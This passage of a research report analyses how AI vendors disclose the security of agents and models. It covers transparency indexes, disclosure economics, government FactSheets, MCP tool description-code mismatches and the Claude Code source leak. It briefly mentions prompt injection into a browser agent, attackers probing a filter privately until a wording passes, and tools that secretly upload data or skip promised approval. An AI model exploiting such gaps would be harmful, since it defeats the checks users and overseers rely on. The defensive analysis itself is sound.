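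Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies using a report on each. Seven companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) wrote their own reports and averaged 54 points. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, and those companies averaged 25 points.

Part of the gap exists because companies that write their own reports can disclose new information in them. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other resources, only these companies scored any points. To see how much of the gap came from who wrote the report, the researchers picked six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or a change log. On these, the self-reporting companies averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5. The self-reporting companies seem to be more open, but the difference is much smaller than in the headline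 scores.

In 2025 the researchers also gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for every indicator. IBM's answers almost always follow the format of these examples, and IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Following the examples was not improper, since the researchers wanted clear and comparable answers. But a high score reflects willingness to fill in a long form carefully as well as openness, and Wan and colleagues write that effort has a considerable influence on scores.

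Anthropic did not write a report but corresponded with the researchers at length. The paper gives Anthropic's score as 46 in one place and 43 in another, but only 46 is consistent with the paper's average across all 13 companies.

### Disclosures that companies dropped

The nine unchanged indicators allow a fairer comparison over time, and Wan and colleagues found several cases in which a company disclosed something in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Mistral moved from a model that anyone could download to a closed one, which was more a change in the product than a withdrawal of information.

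Two of the changes matter more for security. In 2024 Amazon told customers that it would notify them of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to migrate. For its newer Nova models, the company said that it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol, although its Bedrock service labels each model with a lifecycle stage. Assessors therefore have less information for determining which version of a model was running on a given day.

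The researchers also compared what OpenAI had written about enforcing its usage rules, which falls outside the nine unchanged indicators. Its system card for GPT-4 described reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans. Its card for o3, the model scored in 2025, gave much less detail. The measures in the GPT-4 card applied across OpenAI's service, and the company may still use all of them, but a reader of the o3 card has no current statement to rely on.

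These comparisons are between documents for different models, so a company did not necessarily delete anything. The effect on outsiders is still similar to that of a deletion, because a statement about an old model does not carry over to its successor.

### Model cards by the hundred

The companies in these indexes are mostly large. Smaller developers publish on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where each model's page can include a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models there in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75% had some safety-specific content, but only 21% referred to an acceptable use policy.

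The safety figures come from a keyword search. Information security was the most common topic, with at least one matching word in the cards of 288 models. A match could be a detailed account of testing or a passing remark. The researchers found that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no test method or observed failure that would let anyone check them.

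The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model card contained, while the developer's identity mattered a good deal. A buyer cannot infer from a model's wide use that its users have examined its documentation.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 Hugging Face model cards closely and graded each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance measures. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The material they reviewed, which also included the documentation of five leading models, used 947 different section names, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Searching cards for one fixed heading will therefore often mark a topic as missing when it is covered under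 another name.

### The parts around the model

Most of this documentation concerns models, but a buyer's security questions are usually about systems. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the software company Red Hat, argue that most system cards, despite their name, also concentrate on the model. They say the cards omit the surrounding software and its security controls: who can log in and what they may do, how the system isolates workloads, whether its software is up to date, what it logs and for how long, and how many requests it accepts.

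One example is an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's own documents. Its risk often depends more on who can read the document store, what the connectors can reach and what remains in the cache than on which model it uses. If the assistant leaks a salary file, the cause may be a cache that kept the file too long, which even a thorough model evaluation would not have revealed.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues make this argument without a count of cards to support it. Their proposed template is also less demanding than the argument suggests. It requires a high-level overview of the architecture but makes the hosting platform and the details of the agent's design optional.

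The counts give the argument some support. In their findings and discussion, Staufer and colleagues say that only four agents have their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they count only two, ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product. Codex belongs in the count because OpenAI has published separate cards for it. Including Claude Code is harder to justify because the survey's own entry for it cites only the card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. On that evidence, three would be a better count than four or two. By any of these counts, most of the thirty agents have no system card of their own.

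Claude Code is the only agent for which the researchers filled all eight safety fields, and they chose its entry as their published sample because it was so well documented. Four of the eight fields (the risks evaluated, the internal results, the outside testing and the benchmarks) refer to the Opus 4.5 card. Under the annotation guide, evaluations of a model alone do not count as evaluations of an agent unless properly put in context. The Opus card does contain a section on misuse of agents and a test of attacks on tool use, so the researchers may have thought it met this condition. Yet they leave Claude Code off their list of agents with third-party testing, so the entry and the summary conflict.

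The surveys of models could not have revealed the missing controls, because the researchers did not look for them. Neither the 100 indicators in Wan and colleagues' index nor the checklist that Mamirov and colleagues devised to score documentation specifically covers an agent's permissions, its isolation or a log of its actions. A company could earn full marks on either without telling buyers what its agent can delete.

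### How far to trust a score

Scores depend heavily on the checklist. Mamirov and colleagues graded 50 models, using an automated search to collect public documents and three language models to vote on how complete each topic was. xAI scored around 80%, among the best. In the same month, Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100, tied for the lowest score. Mamirov and colleagues may have covered newer xAI models, but much of the difference comes from the choice of topics. They give 45% of the marks for safety evaluations and critical risks, on which xAI publishes a fair amount. Wan and colleagues give about a third of their points for the resources used to build a model, on which xAI publishes almost nothing.

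A single counting rule can also have a large effect. Chae and colleagues did not count the usage policy for Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19% of their sample, because the model cards and licences do not refer to it. Counting it would have raised the share of models with a usage policy from 21% to about 40%. The rule is defensible, since a developer who reads only the card would never learn of the policy, but a reader who sees only the 21% figure cannot tell how much it depends on that rule.

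None of these scores measures whether a statement is true. IBM gets its point for risk evaluation because it published the results, including a score of 0.85 for one model on explicit content, and it would get the same point if the true figure were 0.5. Wan and colleagues also award points to a company that lacks a piece of information if it says so and names whoever has it. This is a sensible way to reward candour, but readers who take the score as a measure of outsiders' knowledge will overestimate that knowledge.

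One vendor might isolate every task in its own virtual machine but never write about it, while another's web page still describes a sandbox that its engineers have removed. A survey of documents would record isolation only for the second vendor, so an assessor who used the survey to rate security would rank the two products in the wrong order.

Fuller documentation might still go with better security on average, since a company with the staff to write a long card may also have the staff to fix faults, but the surveys cannot settle this. The eight agents with known incidents or security concerns include both Claude Code, which has the fullest safety entry, and Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented isolation for Comet, and security researchers found several ways to inject prompts into it. Researchers and attackers also look hardest at famous products,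 so a product may have a clean record only because nobody has tried to attack it.

The counts are most reliable for showing what the public could find at a particular time, and both indexes describe products from 2025. A buyer can use them to decide what to ask. For instance, a buyer who sees the blank beside HubSpot's penetration test could ask for the Packetlabs report, with its date and scope, before signing.

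Counts of public disclosure are less suitable for ranking vendors. Casper and colleagues declined to publish a scorecard from the first agent index partly because they feared that developers would game it with perfunctory, selective disclosures. A vendor could fill an index's sandboxing field by publishing one paragraph on a help page, and the researchers would have to record it whether or not the sandbox existed.

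## Why vendors leave things out

An assessor could learn more from a blank entry by knowing why the vendor left it blank. The vendor may be hiding a weakness, guarding a trade secret, or unable to answer. Economists studied the general problem of sellers withholding information in the early 1980s, starting from the idea that a seller should hardly ever gain by staying silent.

### Why silence should give a bad product away

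Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows a product's quality and buyers who do not. The seller may be vague or say nothing but cannot lie, because buyers can easily check any statement after the sale and hold the seller to it. Suppose a box that can hold up to 100 apples is labeled "at least six". A sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

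The same argument applies to AI products. Suppose five vendors sell email agents that look alike, but differences in security make them worth $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 a year to a buyer. Each vendor has a test report that proves what its agent is worth and can show it for free. If none of them shows its report, the buyer cannot tell the agents apart and pays the average, $60,000.

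The two best vendors can then earn more by showing their reports. Once they do, the buyer knows that any silent vendor is one of the other three, whose agents are worth $40,000 on average. The vendor with the $60,000 agent now gains by disclosing too. The two remaining agents are worth $30,000 on average, so the vendor with the $40,000 agent also discloses. Only the worst vendor has no reason to show its report, and the buyer can work out what its agent is worth anyway.

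Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. If this described the market for AI agents, every agent without a documented sandbox would lack one, and a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

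Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports as many of the most favourable facts as the buyer can absorb, so the buyer should assume that every omitted fact is no better than the least favourable one reported. A buyer can reasonably read a trust centre page with room for half a dozen badges the same way.

### Costs and doubts

The result that sellers disclose everything fails if they lose something by disclosing. Verrecchia showed this in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001) summarises the finding that the more a firm would lose by disclosing its news, the better that news must be before the firm will disclose it. The loss need not be money, and a vendor may lose more from what competitors learn than from the work of writing the answer.

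Suppose that showing a report costs each vendor in the example $25,000. If all five start out silent, the best vendor still discloses, because it keeps $75,000 after the cost, compared with the average price of $60,000 if it stays silent. The average for the other four is then $50,000, so the vendor with the $80,000 agent discloses and keeps $55,000. The average for the remaining three is $40,000. The vendor with the $60,000 agent would keep only $35,000 by disclosing, so it stays silent, although its agent is worth more than the price it gets. At a cost of $45,000, not even the best vendor would disclose.

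Richardson also reports Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. If that carries over to AI vendors, one with a thorough penetration test has more reason to publish its results than one with a loose internal review.

A seller can also withhold information more safely when buyers are unsure what it knows. Milgrom noted that his result depends on the buyer being able to verify even a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that managers can hold back information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business, because investors cannot be sure the managers have a forecast to release.

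Suppose there are ten vendors, two at each level of worth, and disclosure is free again. One vendor in each pair has a test report, and the other has never commissioned a test. A buyer cannot tell whether a silent vendor has no report or is hiding one. The five untested agents are worth $60,000 on average, so the tested vendors with the two worst results gain by staying silent too. The seven silent agents are worth about $51,000 on average, so a vendor whose report proves that its agent is worth $20,000 can hide the report and charge more than twice that.

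| Agent's worth | Disclosure is free | Disclosure costs $25,000 | Half the vendors have no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Discloses | Discloses | Discloses |
| $80,000 | Discloses | Discloses | Discloses |
| $60,000 | Discloses | Silent | Discloses |
| $40,000 | Discloses | Silent | Silent |
| $20,000 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Price of a silent vendor's agent | $20,000 | $40,000 | About $51,000 |

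The last column shows what vendors with reports do, assuming that untested agents are as good as tested ones. If vendors who skip testing tend to have worse products, buyers should pay less for products without published reports, and fewer vendors would gain from withholding theirs.

Outside events can reveal that a vendor has been withholding information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers investors who learn bad news from a source other than the managers. If the managers then produce information showing that things are not as bad as feared, investors can infer that they had it all along. In the same way, a vendor that responds to reports of a flaw by publishing a six-month-old test reveals that it had withheld the test for six months.

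How plausibly a vendor can claim not to know something depends on the question. It may well have no results on how its agent resists prompt injection, and it may not know what data went into a model it rents. But it knows whether its own agent runs in a sandbox by default. An assessor should therefore be more suspicious when a vendor leaves out information about its product's design than when it leaves out test results, unless answering could itself harm the vendor.

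### Statements that nobody can check

Everything so far assumes that buyers can check what sellers tell them. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients can't verify this claim because "best" is undefined, but they can look up where the doctor went to medical school and how many malpractice suits he has faced.

A buyer learns little from an uncheckable statement because a vendor with a bad product can make it as easily as a vendor with a good one. If all five vendors in the example wrote "enterprise-grade security" and none could prove it, the buyer would again pay $60,000 for each agent. Grossman treats a claim that the seller will not stand behind as equivalent to saying nothing. This is an economic reason to prefer the auditable claims that Zhao and colleagues describe, since an audit could show them to be false.

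A buyer can count the apples after opening the box, but, as with the email agent, a clean record does not establish whether a system has a security property. For cases like this, Grossman suggests a warranty against something easy to observe. Few buyers can judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can all tell when it breaks down. If the seller offers less than full cover, buyers suspect that the car is bad.

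For an AI vendor, the nearest equivalent of a full guarantee would be a promise to pay for losses from a breach. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but the chance of a breach also depends on who attacks and how the customer has configured the agent. Vendors therefore have an innocent reason to refuse a full guarantee, so a buyer can infer less from the refusal.

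### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender held private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. The researchers also recorded the players' stated beliefs, which let them look for where the theory's chain of reasoning broke.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the predicted chain of disclosure started but then stopped. They had good reason to stop there, because how much they withheld closely followed how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. The mistake was made by the many receivers who, without repeated feedback, were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

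In the example with five vendors and free disclosure, a buyer who isn't sceptical enough might keep paying $45,000 for any silent vendor's agent. The vendors with the $20,000 and $40,000 agents would both keep quiet, and the buyer would overpay by $15,000 on average without any vendor having to lie.

The researchers in the experiment knew exactly what each sender was withholding, which would be hard to know in a study of real vendors. But the players were not security buyers, who have more at stake and may have learned to distrust vendors. Buyers can also ask questions and refuse to sign until they get answers. However, they seldom get the feedback that receivers needed. A company that picks an agent with no documented sandbox may never find out whether the agent had one.

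### Thirty-nine completed forms

The AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions, provides evidence from real vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote it for public agencies to give to companies that want to sell them AI. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, and vendors must complete one to join. Its reviewers mostly check that a form is complete and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

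In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that are not public. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Two researchers separately scored the forms on four topics, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and a score of 3 meant substantive disclosure.

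Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, where 16 of the 39 forms scored 3. On training data, 22 forms scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3. In typical low-scoring answers, vendors wrote that a dataset was "collected with proprietary methods" or contained "tens of thousands of images". Answers about governance often had just as little detail. Asked for material on their responsible AI strategy, many vendors left the field blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

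Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Vendors who did give numbers rarely described the test behind them. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none used a public dataset that would let a buyer compare products. Others answered with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time staff spend writing reports. That figure would not help anyone judge how often the reports are wrong.

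None of the four scored topics is security, so the study can't show how often these vendors describe isolation, permissions or logging. Its account of why people fill in a form this way is more useful.

### A sales page, a test and an introduction

Interviewees wanted the FactSheet to serve several purposes, and vendors commonly saw it as a way to promote their products. One hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on the form, which makes sense when the registry works as a public marketplace. Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist at a small city had no interest in how a product worked and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?"

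Both sides also wanted the form to help agencies judge quality. Agency staff asked for specifics about data and governance, including whether a system would keep training on the city's data. Most vendors supported more rigorous evaluation, often because they thought it would set their products apart, which fits the theory. People on both sides admitted that agencies might lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers.

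The remaining purpose was to start a relationship with the vendor. An incomplete answer does less harm here because the agency can follow up. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, the agency can ask who the reviewers are and what they look at. A privacy specialist described a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it knew the agency's questions were not a "gotcha".

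A vendor writing for the marketplace has good reason to leave out the weaknesses that an evaluator most needs to know about. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not base its planned quality certification on FactSheets alone, and that agencies combine the form with audits, pilots or system tests. This seems right. Some of the forms' vagueness may also come from publishing them, but the study doesn't compare the public forms with the restricted ones, which might have shown how much publication matters.

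Agencies often rely on certificates of a vendor's general practices, such as SOC 2 or ISO certificates, in place of evidence about the product. No comparable certificates exist for how a model behaves or whether it suits a particular use, so agencies depend on whatever the vendor volunteers on those matters. An agency that accepts a certificate as proof of good security also has less reason to press for answers about the agent itself.

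### What the vendors said was stopping them

Vendors' main worry was that their answers would reach competitors. US public-records laws let people request documents held by government agencies, so vendors treated anything they wrote to an agency as potentially public. They were most protective of their prompts, fine-tuning methods and internal rules of thumb. "That's our edge," one told the researchers. Some feared that a competitor could reconstruct a product's logic or infer its architecture from a detailed form. These worries were strongest among small firms with little legal support.

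Vendors also left out information they did not have. Many build on a larger company's model and have no access to its training data, licences or internal workings. Some used the form to show where their responsibility ended, and several suggested a standard answer they could select for common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

These obstacles match the two exceptions in the theory. Disclosure can harm a vendor by exposing information to competitors, and a vendor that depends on a supplier may plausibly have nothing to disclose. But both reasons justify less silence about security than about training data. A vendor that rents its model still decides which tools the agent can call, which files it can read and when a person must approve an action. It can disclose those decisions without revealing a prompt.

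The interviews are weaker evidence of motive than they may appear. A vendor that left out its test results because they were poor would be unlikely to tell a researcher so, and would probably find it more comfortable to say that competitors might see them. The laboratory game suggests that people often hide bad news when doing so benefits them, but the interviews could not confirm or rule this out here. One person can also have conflicting motives. One vendor said both that sharing more had led to better opportunities with governments and that anything on the form "could get right into your competitor's hands".

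The sample is also unusual. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and recruited people visibly active in it, partly because vendors and officials would speak frankly only to someone they trusted. All the vendors interviewed worked for firms with 200 staff or fewer. The sample lacks companies that avoid voluntary disclosure altogether, and their forms might well have been emptier. Large developers with their own lawyers may have different reasons for withholding information, but the modest average that Wan and colleagues found among such companies shows that small firms are not the only ones that do it.

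### Does secrecy make a system safer?

Vendors also have reasons for secrecy besides avoiding embarrassment. Protecting trade secrets is a strong reason to withhold prompts and training methods, which can be expensive to develop and easy to copy, but a weak reason to withhold most of what a security assessor needs. For example, a competitor gains very little from learning that an agent runs each task in its own virtual machine, because the technique is common.

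Vendors have a reason to be vague because specific claims expose them to more liability. A customer can hold a vendor to "the agent cannot send files outside the company" more easily than to "we take security seriously". Their concern is reasonable, but buyers should prefer the specific claim because the risk of liability would usually make a vendor hesitate to write it if they knew it was false.

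The remaining argument, which security staff often make, is that a detailed description helps attackers. The two obstacles that Kuehnert and colleagues describe concern competitors and suppliers. The traditional reply comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system except the key. By the same reasoning, designers should assume that attackers know how the system works, and a defence that fails as soon as someone describes it is a poor one.

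A sandbox can remain secure even when its design is public. Anyone can learn from Codex's public source code which operating-system features enforce its limits, but knowing this does not get an attacker past them. The same is true of a rule that the mail gateway rejects any attachment without a grant. Publishing such designs also lets outsiders find mistakes before an attacker does, although a small vendor may find that no friendly expert reads what it publishes.

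A filter that tries to recognise prompt injections will misjudge some text. An attacker with a copy of the filter can try thousands of wordings in private until one passes, so keeping its details secret slows attackers down. Secrecy won't stop them, because they can usually buy the product and practise on that. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a vendor to keep the filter secret, but it does mean that nobody should count the filter as a guarantee, and that a vendor with no other protection should tell its customers so.

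Someone who follows Kerckhoffs would withhold passwords, cryptographic keys, customers' data and any flaws the vendor has not yet fixed. A defender of secrecy would also withhold prompts, filter rules, network diagrams and full penetration-test reports. Neither has a good reason to hide whether isolation is on by default, which files and addresses the agent can reach, which actions need approval, or the version and date to which the answers apply, and a vendor could supply these facts with little effort.

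A full penetration-test report is the hardest case, because it may contain both the best evidence that a product is secure and instructions for attacking it. Private buyers can ask to read one under a confidentiality agreement. A public agency may be unable to promise that its copy will stay confidential. It could instead ask to read the report without keeping a copy, or ask for a summary that gives the tester's name, the scope, the dates and the number of serious flaws still open.

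## Comparing documents with code, behaviour and the running system

A vendor could answer every question about isolation, access and approvals and still get some of the answers wrong. To find the errors, someone has to compare the answers with the software, which is easiest where the code is public. Some of the largest comparisons so far concern the descriptions that agents rely on.

### Tool descriptions and the code behind them

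Many agents reach outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. For each tool, the server gives the agent a name, a tool description and the inputs the tool accepts. The protocol does not check that the description matches the code.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared the two for 2,214 servers written in Python, the language of nearly 40% of working MCP servers. They model a tool as a description and a piece of code. From the description they take the functions that the developer claims (Φ_claim) and the effects on the surrounding system that the developer discloses (Ψ_claim). From the code they take the functions that the tool performs (Φ_act) and the effects that it has (Ψ_act). A tool is inconsistent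 when

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act, or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

The claimed functions must match the real ones exactly, and the disclosed effects must include every real effect. Disclosing extra effects is allowed, so a developer does not break the rule by warning that a tool may write to disk when it never does.

Shi and colleagues describe two main types of mismatch, mismatched functionality and undeclared side effects. They divide these into seven subtypes and illustrate each one with a file-search tool.

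| Main type | Subtype | Developer's description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched functionality | Undeclared | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Mismatched functionality | Overclaimed | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only |
| Mismatched functionality | Misclaimed | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Mismatched functionality | Ambiguous | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
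| Undeclared side effects | Heavy resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undeclared side effects | Changed state | Search local files by name | Also opens the folder's permissions to everyone |
| Undeclared side effects | Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the search to a remote server |

Some of the real cases are as bad as the invented ones. The developer of a trading tool wrote that the user must explicitly approve each order, but the code submits orders straight away. A PDF converter uploads the file to an outside service, although its developer describes it as local. Another tool, which is supposed to run database queries "safely" on a table of salaries, runs whatever command it receives and saves the changes. An assessor who relied on the descriptions would have wrongly concluded that the trading tool requires human approval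 and that the converter keeps files on the user's machine.

### How the checker works and how often it errs

Shi and colleagues built a program, DCIChecker, to examine 19,200 tools, which were too many to read by hand. It analyses the server's source code without running the tools. It finds each tool and extracts the description that the agent would see. It then gathers the code that the tool starts with, follows calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as network requests.

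A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the code twice. One prompt asks whether they are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, even about the subtype, a third prompt has the model weigh the reasons and decide. On real tools, the first prompt alone missed more than half of the mismatches. The second prompt alone found them all, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. When a language model checks a vendor's documents against its code, the answer is therefore likely to depend on how the question is worded.

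To measure the checker's error rate, the researchers labelled 400 tools themselves, 200 that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. It had wrongly flagged eight and wrongly passed five, which gives a precision of 96% (the share of flagged tools that really were inconsistent) and a recall of 97.5% (the share of inconsistent tools that it flagged).

The recall figure is too high for the full collection, because flagged tools made up half of the labelled sample but are a much smaller share of the collection. The checker flagged 1,907 tools and passed 15,123. If 2.5% of the passed tools are really inconsistent, as in the sample, it missed about 380. Subtracting the false alarms leaves about 1,830 correct flags, so recall would be nearer 83% and the true number of inconsistent tools about 2,200. This estimate extrapolates from only five errors, but the published total is more likely to be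 too low than too high.

The published share of inconsistent pairs also depends on the denominator. Shi and colleagues report that 9.93% of their 19,200 description-code pairs are inconsistent, but 2,170 of those tools have no description. Among the 17,030 that have one, the share is 11.2%. When a tool has no description, agents see only its name and a list of inputs, so an assessor should count a missing description as a problem too.

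About three quarters of the mismatches concern functionality. The most common subtype is overclaiming, at 35%, possibly because developers describe what they intend to build. The remaining quarter, roughly 470 tools, have undeclared side effects. However, the trading tool's missing approval step shows that an overclaimed function can also be a security problem.

Existing security scanners mostly look for problems other than these mismatches. Of the 197 real mismatches in the labelled sample, Snyk's Agent Scan raised an alert of at least medium severity on 50, and Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, on five. A vendor can therefore truthfully report a clean security scan of a server whose descriptions are wrong.

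### An agent connected to five servers

Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool. If a company connects its agent to five servers drawn independently at random from this collection, the chance that all five are clean is 0.65^5, or about 12%. The agent therefore has about an 88% chance of having at least one tool with a misleading description.

The independence assumption is strong, since a company might take several servers from one developer. Among servers with more than one inconsistent tool, two thirds of the cases belonged to the server's most common subtype, which suggests that developers repeat their mistakes. Companies may also prefer well-known servers whose developers take more care. If the mismatch rate among those were half as high, the chance of at least one mismatch would still be about 62%.

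Five servers would have about 4.3 inconsistent tools on average, whether or not the inconsistencies are independent of one another. A typical choice of five would have fewer, because 183 servers account for 60% of all cases. A buyer would gain more from finding and dropping the worst server than from reading every description with equal care.

### When a mismatch does harm

A misleading description harms nobody if the agent never uses the tool, or notices the problem and works around it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this for agent skills in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*. Skills are packages of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills. About two thirds of the skills had at least one, and the share was nearly as high among skills that people had carefully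 written for a benchmark as among those on GitHub.

The researchers then built 49 tasks, each around one inconsistency, and ran three models on every task without the skill, with the original skill and with a repaired one, for a total of 441 runs. Repairing the skill raised the average score by 0.136 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents read the skill in 97% of runs, so the models differed in how they reacted to the faulty text, not in whether they read it. Following the faulty text caused Haiku to fail in 30% of runs and DeepSeek in 12%.

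Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of inconsistencies is a poor guide to risk. They have good evidence of this for task success, but their result is less reassuring about security. They measured whether the agent finished the job, and a model can only work around a fault that interferes with its task. If a converter uploads a file without declaring it and still returns a perfect transcript, the agent sees no fault. The study also set aside most cases where the code does more than the documentation describes, on the grounds that these are usually harmless, but such cases include undeclared uploads and permission changes.

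*SkillProbe* (2026) points out that most methods for checking documentation against code assume that the author wrote the documentation in good faith. In a public marketplace, someone may write a description to mislead. DCIChecker works the same way for honest and dishonest authors, but because it only reads source code, it could miss behaviour that appears when the server is running. It also cannot check a closed-source server that runs on its owner's machines.

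### A parallel from phone apps

App stores have had a self-reporting scheme for longer. Google requires developers to link to a full privacy policy and complete a "data safety" form, which becomes a short label on the app's store page. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels with the policies for popular apps, using language models to extract the types of data each policy mentions.

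The study found discrepancies for about 53% of 3,400 games and 61% of 1,254 other apps. Its full sample was 7,770 games and 1,711 other apps, but many apps share a policy, so this comparison used only the most downloaded app for each distinct policy.

When a game's policy and label disagreed, the policy usually mentioned data that the label left out. On average, the policy mentioned 82% of the types of data that the label listed as collected, while the label listed only 24% of the types that the policy mentioned. Shared policies explain part of the gap, since a policy written for ten games will mention data that only some of them collect. But when the researchers pooled the labels of all games under the same policy, the 24% rose by only about nine percentage points. Silva and colleagues suspect that some developers also list extra types of data in a policy to protect themselves.

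Both documents come from the developer, so comparing them cannot show which is right. The researchers therefore also examined the code of several thousand games for permissions and functions that could reach sensitive data. The policies covered 66.8% of these potential accesses and the labels 36.4%. The code of 98% of the games could reach location data, but fewer than 40% of labels mentioned it. This analysis shows what the code could do, and some of that code may sit in an advertising library that never runs. Silva and colleagues cite another study that observed nearly 5,000 Android apps as they ran and found that 81% misrepresented their data practices.

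Many of these errors may be honest mistakes. Earlier work described by Silva and colleagues found that developers struggle with Google's abstract definitions and lack tools to check what their own apps collect. An AI vendor that rents its model and connects a dozen outside tools is in a similar position. The app stores' experience also suggests that a standard form may not fix vague documentation. Google made its form compulsory, but developers' short answers were less complete than their long, badly written policies.

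### What Claude Code's source added to its documentation

Assessors can rarely make this kind of comparison for a leading commercial agent, because its code is closed. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its agent Claude Code. The company had uploaded version 2.1.88 to the public registry npm with a source map, a debugging file from which anyone could recover the original code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March, and within hours people had copied the code to several public archives.

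The file exposed nearly 2,000 source files and more than 512,000 lines of code. In a statement that The Hacker News (2026) reproduced, Anthropic called it a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach" and said no sensitive customer data was involved. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that it was the second such incident in just over a year.

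Claude Code is a good test case because it had the fullest entry of the thirty agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues. If it had large undocumented parts, the others probably have more.

The code matched Anthropic's documentation of the sandbox. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the exposed source for *Harness Engineering*, a study of eleven coding agents, and found a sandbox that the user has to turn on and that uses the operating system's own isolation features. The code also settled how approvals work in Claude Code's "auto" mode. Crosley, who writes a guide to the product and had spent months inferring its workings from its behaviour, reports that a separate model judges each tool call. A buyer who reads that every action passes an approval check should ask whether a person or a model does it.

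Barbaste and colleagues also reported details that most buyers would not look for. They counted 43 built-in tools and found that when a background helper agent needs the user's permission, the software refuses the request because nobody is there to answer. This is a sensible default that a security team would want to know about.

The source also contained things that Anthropic had chosen not to announce. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes potential future features called Kairos and autoDream, and Crosley describes a module that strips internal codenames and has no switch to force it off. Companies ordinarily keep quiet about unreleased features, but their presence makes source code tricky evidence, because a reader could report a function that no customer can use.

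Anthropic had already published the answers to the basic questions about Claude Code's isolation, and none of this would have changed them. Most of what the public documents left out was how the parts fit together, which an assessor needs to know to judge whether one safeguard still works when another fails.

### Eleven agents read from their source

Barbaste and colleagues studied releases from July 2026, except for Claude Code, where the newest source they had was the March copy. They warn that the version on sale in July may differ.

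Their clearest security result concerns isolation. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have built-in sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, and two research-oriented tools, OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent, can run commands in containers. Hermes, a large open-source agent, leaves isolation to whichever outside environment the user picks and provides none on the user's own machine. The other five, Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw, have no built-in sandbox. Reading the code confirms this absence, which a blank survey entry alone would not.

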